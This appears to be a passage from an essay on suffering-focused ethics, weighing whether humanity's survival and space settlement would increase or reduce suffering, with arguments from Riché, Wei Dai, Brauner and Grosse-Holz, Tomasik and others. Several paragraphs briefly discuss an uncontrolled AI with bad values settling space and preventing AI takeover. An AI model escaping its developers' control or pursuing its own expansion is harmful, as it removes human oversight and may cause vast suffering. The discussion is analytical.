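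The 84% figure relies on a disputed idea about decisions. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of us who will choose whatever we choose, and Riché counts the effects of their choices as effects of ours. We have more copies if civilisations are common, so on this view our choice matters more in that case, and we should give that case extra weight when deciding. Someone who cares only about the effects of her own actions has much less reason to assume that others would take our place. In a comment Riché quotes, MacAskill said one could reasonably put the chance that aliens would settle the same stars at 90%. Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

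The 90% figure rests mainly on ignorance, because if we know nothing that sets humanity apart from other civilisations, we should expect similar results from both. Riché also argues that the people who shape a civilisation's expansion are the winners of a long series of contests. The first kinds of life took over their planets, the first intelligent species took over from other animals, and the most innovative countries and companies got ahead of their rivals. If the same contests happen everywhere, the winners may vary less than we imagine. He calls his estimates speculative, and his post on these contests doesn't review the arguments against similarity.

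Either of two things would justify treating humanity as an exception. We might find that humans are very unusual in some respect, and also know how this would affect the distant future. Being a little kinder than average wouldn't be enough if we couldn't tell whether the kindness would last. Or someone might value only her own precise ideals, believe that aliens hold very different ones, and expect our successors to keep hers.

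The 2017 author made a similar-sounding remark, that the civilisation we would become on reflection isn't clearly better than a random one, but he had a different reason. He thought most s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering. Our compassion could then be the sort of exception Riché asks for, but it would make us worse than average if it attracted more suffering through threats than it prevented.

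Riché's model assumes that civilisations create positive value, but the same calculation works for suffering. If our descendants would cause 100 units of suffering and others would cause 75 in their place, human extinction would prevent only 25. Reducing the suffering our descendants cause by 30% would prevent 30. Assuming that humanity is typical therefore gives both those who favour human survival and those who oppose it less reason to care whether humanity survives, and more reason to improve what it does.

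It also changes the value of preventing an uncontrolled AI from leaving Earth, which is part of what Riché calls "Plan B". He suggests giving early AI systems a dislike of settling space, which their developers could remove later if the systems remained under control. In his model, an AI with bad values creates nothing worthwhile, while aliens might have used the same stars well. In his optimistic scenario, AI has a 50% chance of having good values, and an AI with bad values has a 50% chance of settling space. If a good future is worth 1, his formulas give these values for each unit of added probability.

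| Aim | If nobody would replace us | If others would create 75% as much value |
|---|---|---|
| Make humanity or its AI more likely to settle space, without improving their values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keep an AI with bad values from settling space | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who cares only about suffering can't simply adopt these figures. If the average alien civilisation is bad, as the 2017 author believed, an AI that filled space with unconscious machines would be an improvement on it, but one that filled its factories with suffering workers could be much worse. In a forum comment, Riché stresses that an uncontrolled AI is not just another typical civilisation and that he thinks releasing one would be strongly negative.

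### Leaving the question to wiser successors

Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory, argued in the 2017 discussion that there was no point in trying to work out whether civilisations that hate suffering do more good than harm until people know much more about decision theory and ethics. He thought that anyone who answers now will probably get it wrong, and that it would be a mistake to make our civilisation hate suffering, or to stop it from doing so, based on a guess.

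Wei Dai preferred to keep civilisation going until someone could answer the question properly. A well-designed AI in control of our civilisation could take its time considering it. If the AI found that mature civilisations that hate suffering cause more of it, it could choose not to turn ours into one. It might be too late to change course by then, but Wei Dai asked why, if so, it wasn't already too late for us.

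On one view, the question can wait only if the careful thinking comes before any irreversible steps, which is also the idea behind the long reflection. Launching self-copying probes is one such step, because a civilisation on a single planet can still decide against it but can't call the probes back later. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* takes seriously the chance that events within our lifetimes will have very long-lasting effects. If they do, others may settle the question before the people who postponed it return to it.

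Choosing not to hate suffering would also be a drastic remedy. Nobody would then gain by threatening the civilisation with suffering, so T would fall in the suffering balance. But the civilisation would also lose its motive to prevent suffering elsewhere or avoid it at home, so P would fall and b might rise. A wise successor would presumably try reliable refusal or surrogate goals first.

The person who made the original guess replied that the answer matters a great deal in deciding whether preventing extinction is useful. He agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could easily justify waiting, but thought the argument failed for someone committed to a purely suffering-focused view, since on that view more mature civilisations are bad. Wei Dai answered that civilisations that hate suffering seemed just as likely to reduce it overall, so he would wait even if he cared only about suffering.

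On that view, waiting can reduce suffering only if a wise successor could relieve suffering elsewhere or keep out something worse. In a universe that is otherwise empty and will stay that way, even a wise successor could only avoid adding suffering. Suppose a wise successor would prevent 20 units of suffering elsewhere and an unwise one would cause 10. If the chance of a wise one is 40%, waiting prevents a net 2 units on average, but if it is 30%, waiting adds 1.

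In the same discussion, Lukas Gloor suggested that a successor might also fail to answer the question correctly if it had the wrong decision theory or the wrong priors, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. For example, a successor that began almost certain that machines can't suffer might dismiss every sign that they do. It might also be unable to notice the mistake, because it would check its reasoning with the same priors. Gloor said he had no idea how likely this was, and that a flawed successor might well repair itself.

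Wei Dai's argument assumes that ignorance is a reason to keep our civilisation going. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, argues that we may have little or no idea whether the long-term future is good or bad on balance. It finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Preventing extinction still saves the people alive today, but the vast future adds much less to the case for it if we can't tell whether that future would be good.

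### Whether our successors would choose to stop

Our descendants can decide whether to settle space only if humanity survives. The benefit of being able to decide later, with more knowledge, is called option value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that it exists only if our descendants would make a better decision than we would and could carry it out. They would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and the ability to stop every group that might otherwise go ahead. If each of these conditions had an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 22%.

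In practice, the chance that a civilisation decides against settling space is linked to how bad settlement would be. People who care enough to give it up would probably have settled space fairly humanely, while indifferent or malicious rulers would cause most of the suffering and wouldn't stop. Suppose there is a 60% chance that conscientious people are in charge. Settlement under them would cause 1 unit of suffering, but they would call it off. In the other 40% of cases, ruthless rulers go ahead and cause 100 units. Expected suffering without the option to stop is 40.6 units, and the option removes 0.6 of them, or about 1.5%. If both kinds of ruler had a 60% chance of stopping, the option would remove 60% of the expected suffering.

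Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value of leaving the decision to our descendants at 0.07, in a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, descendants who always stopped when settlement would be bad would add about 0.22. On that assumption, the estimated option value is roughly a third of what it would be if descendants always chose correctly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the option is worth less to people whose moral views are unlikely to change, because they can learn only facts by waiting.

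This is a serious problem for Wei Dai's proposal, but he was imagining a well-designed successor. His argument is a better reason to make such a successor more likely than to expect things to turn out well if we survive.

### What each view recommends

If mature civilisations reduce the risk, the main priorities are to survive and to learn to deal with threats. Survival helps only if our civilisation's members still care about preventing suffering when it becomes powerful, so there is also a reason to protect that concern.

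If power increases the risk, helping humanity survive has little appeal as a way to reduce suffering. But DiGiovanni argues strongly against trying to make extinction more likely, because doing so would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and betray people with other values. It could also cause a disaster that humanity survives but that leaves it with worse prospects. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count against it.

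Tomasik recommends a compromise instead. People worried about suffering would stop resisting space settlement, and its supporters would agree not to spread wild animals or run painful simulations. He thinks opponents have only a tiny chance of stopping settlement, because those who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the power. If opposition has a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering and a compromise would reliably prevent 10% of it, the compromise prevents ten times as much suffering in expectation. Opponents would also benefit from the compromise if they turned out to be wrong about settlement.

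If the danger lies in the period after a civilisation gains power but before it gains wisdom, the priority is to delay irreversible steps and improve people's values and institutions in the meantime. Survival still matters on this view, but hurrying towards maturity could be a mistake. Riché's assumption that humanity is typical also favours working to improve values over working to ensure survival.

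In practice, work that prevents extinction often also improves the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to cause a collapse than to kill everyone, and that survivors might have worse values and develop dangerous technology less carefully. They estimate that preventing such collapses does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. Even on the moral view least favourable to preventing extinction, they rate work targeted at preventing it as roughly neutral, and work against an AI takeover as probably good. DiGiovanni replies that people who want more cooperation could promote it directly, and that a collapse would also make the settlement of space slightly less likely.

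In his early essay, Tomasik weighed these effects for nuclear war. He supposed a 0.4% chance that a war would end technological progress for good, and a 16% chance of a war that civilisation survives but that makes its future 5% more barbaric. Preventing war would then do harm by making settlement more likely, and good by making it less barbaric. He admitted choosing the numbers so that the two effects cancelled exactly. But he seems to have overstated the harm. He put the chance of settlement at only 20%, so preserving technological progress would lead to settlement only about one time in five. With that correction, the benefit is five times the harm.

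The 2017 author also proposed a compromise. Everyone would spend some time studying s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them, and people focused on suffering would do fewer things that make the world's destruction more likely. Because he was concerned about threats, he added that everyone else should offer people focused on suffering what they would offer if those people were reasonable and never used extortion, whatever those people are planning. Otherwise, a group could win larger concessions by making more alarming plans.
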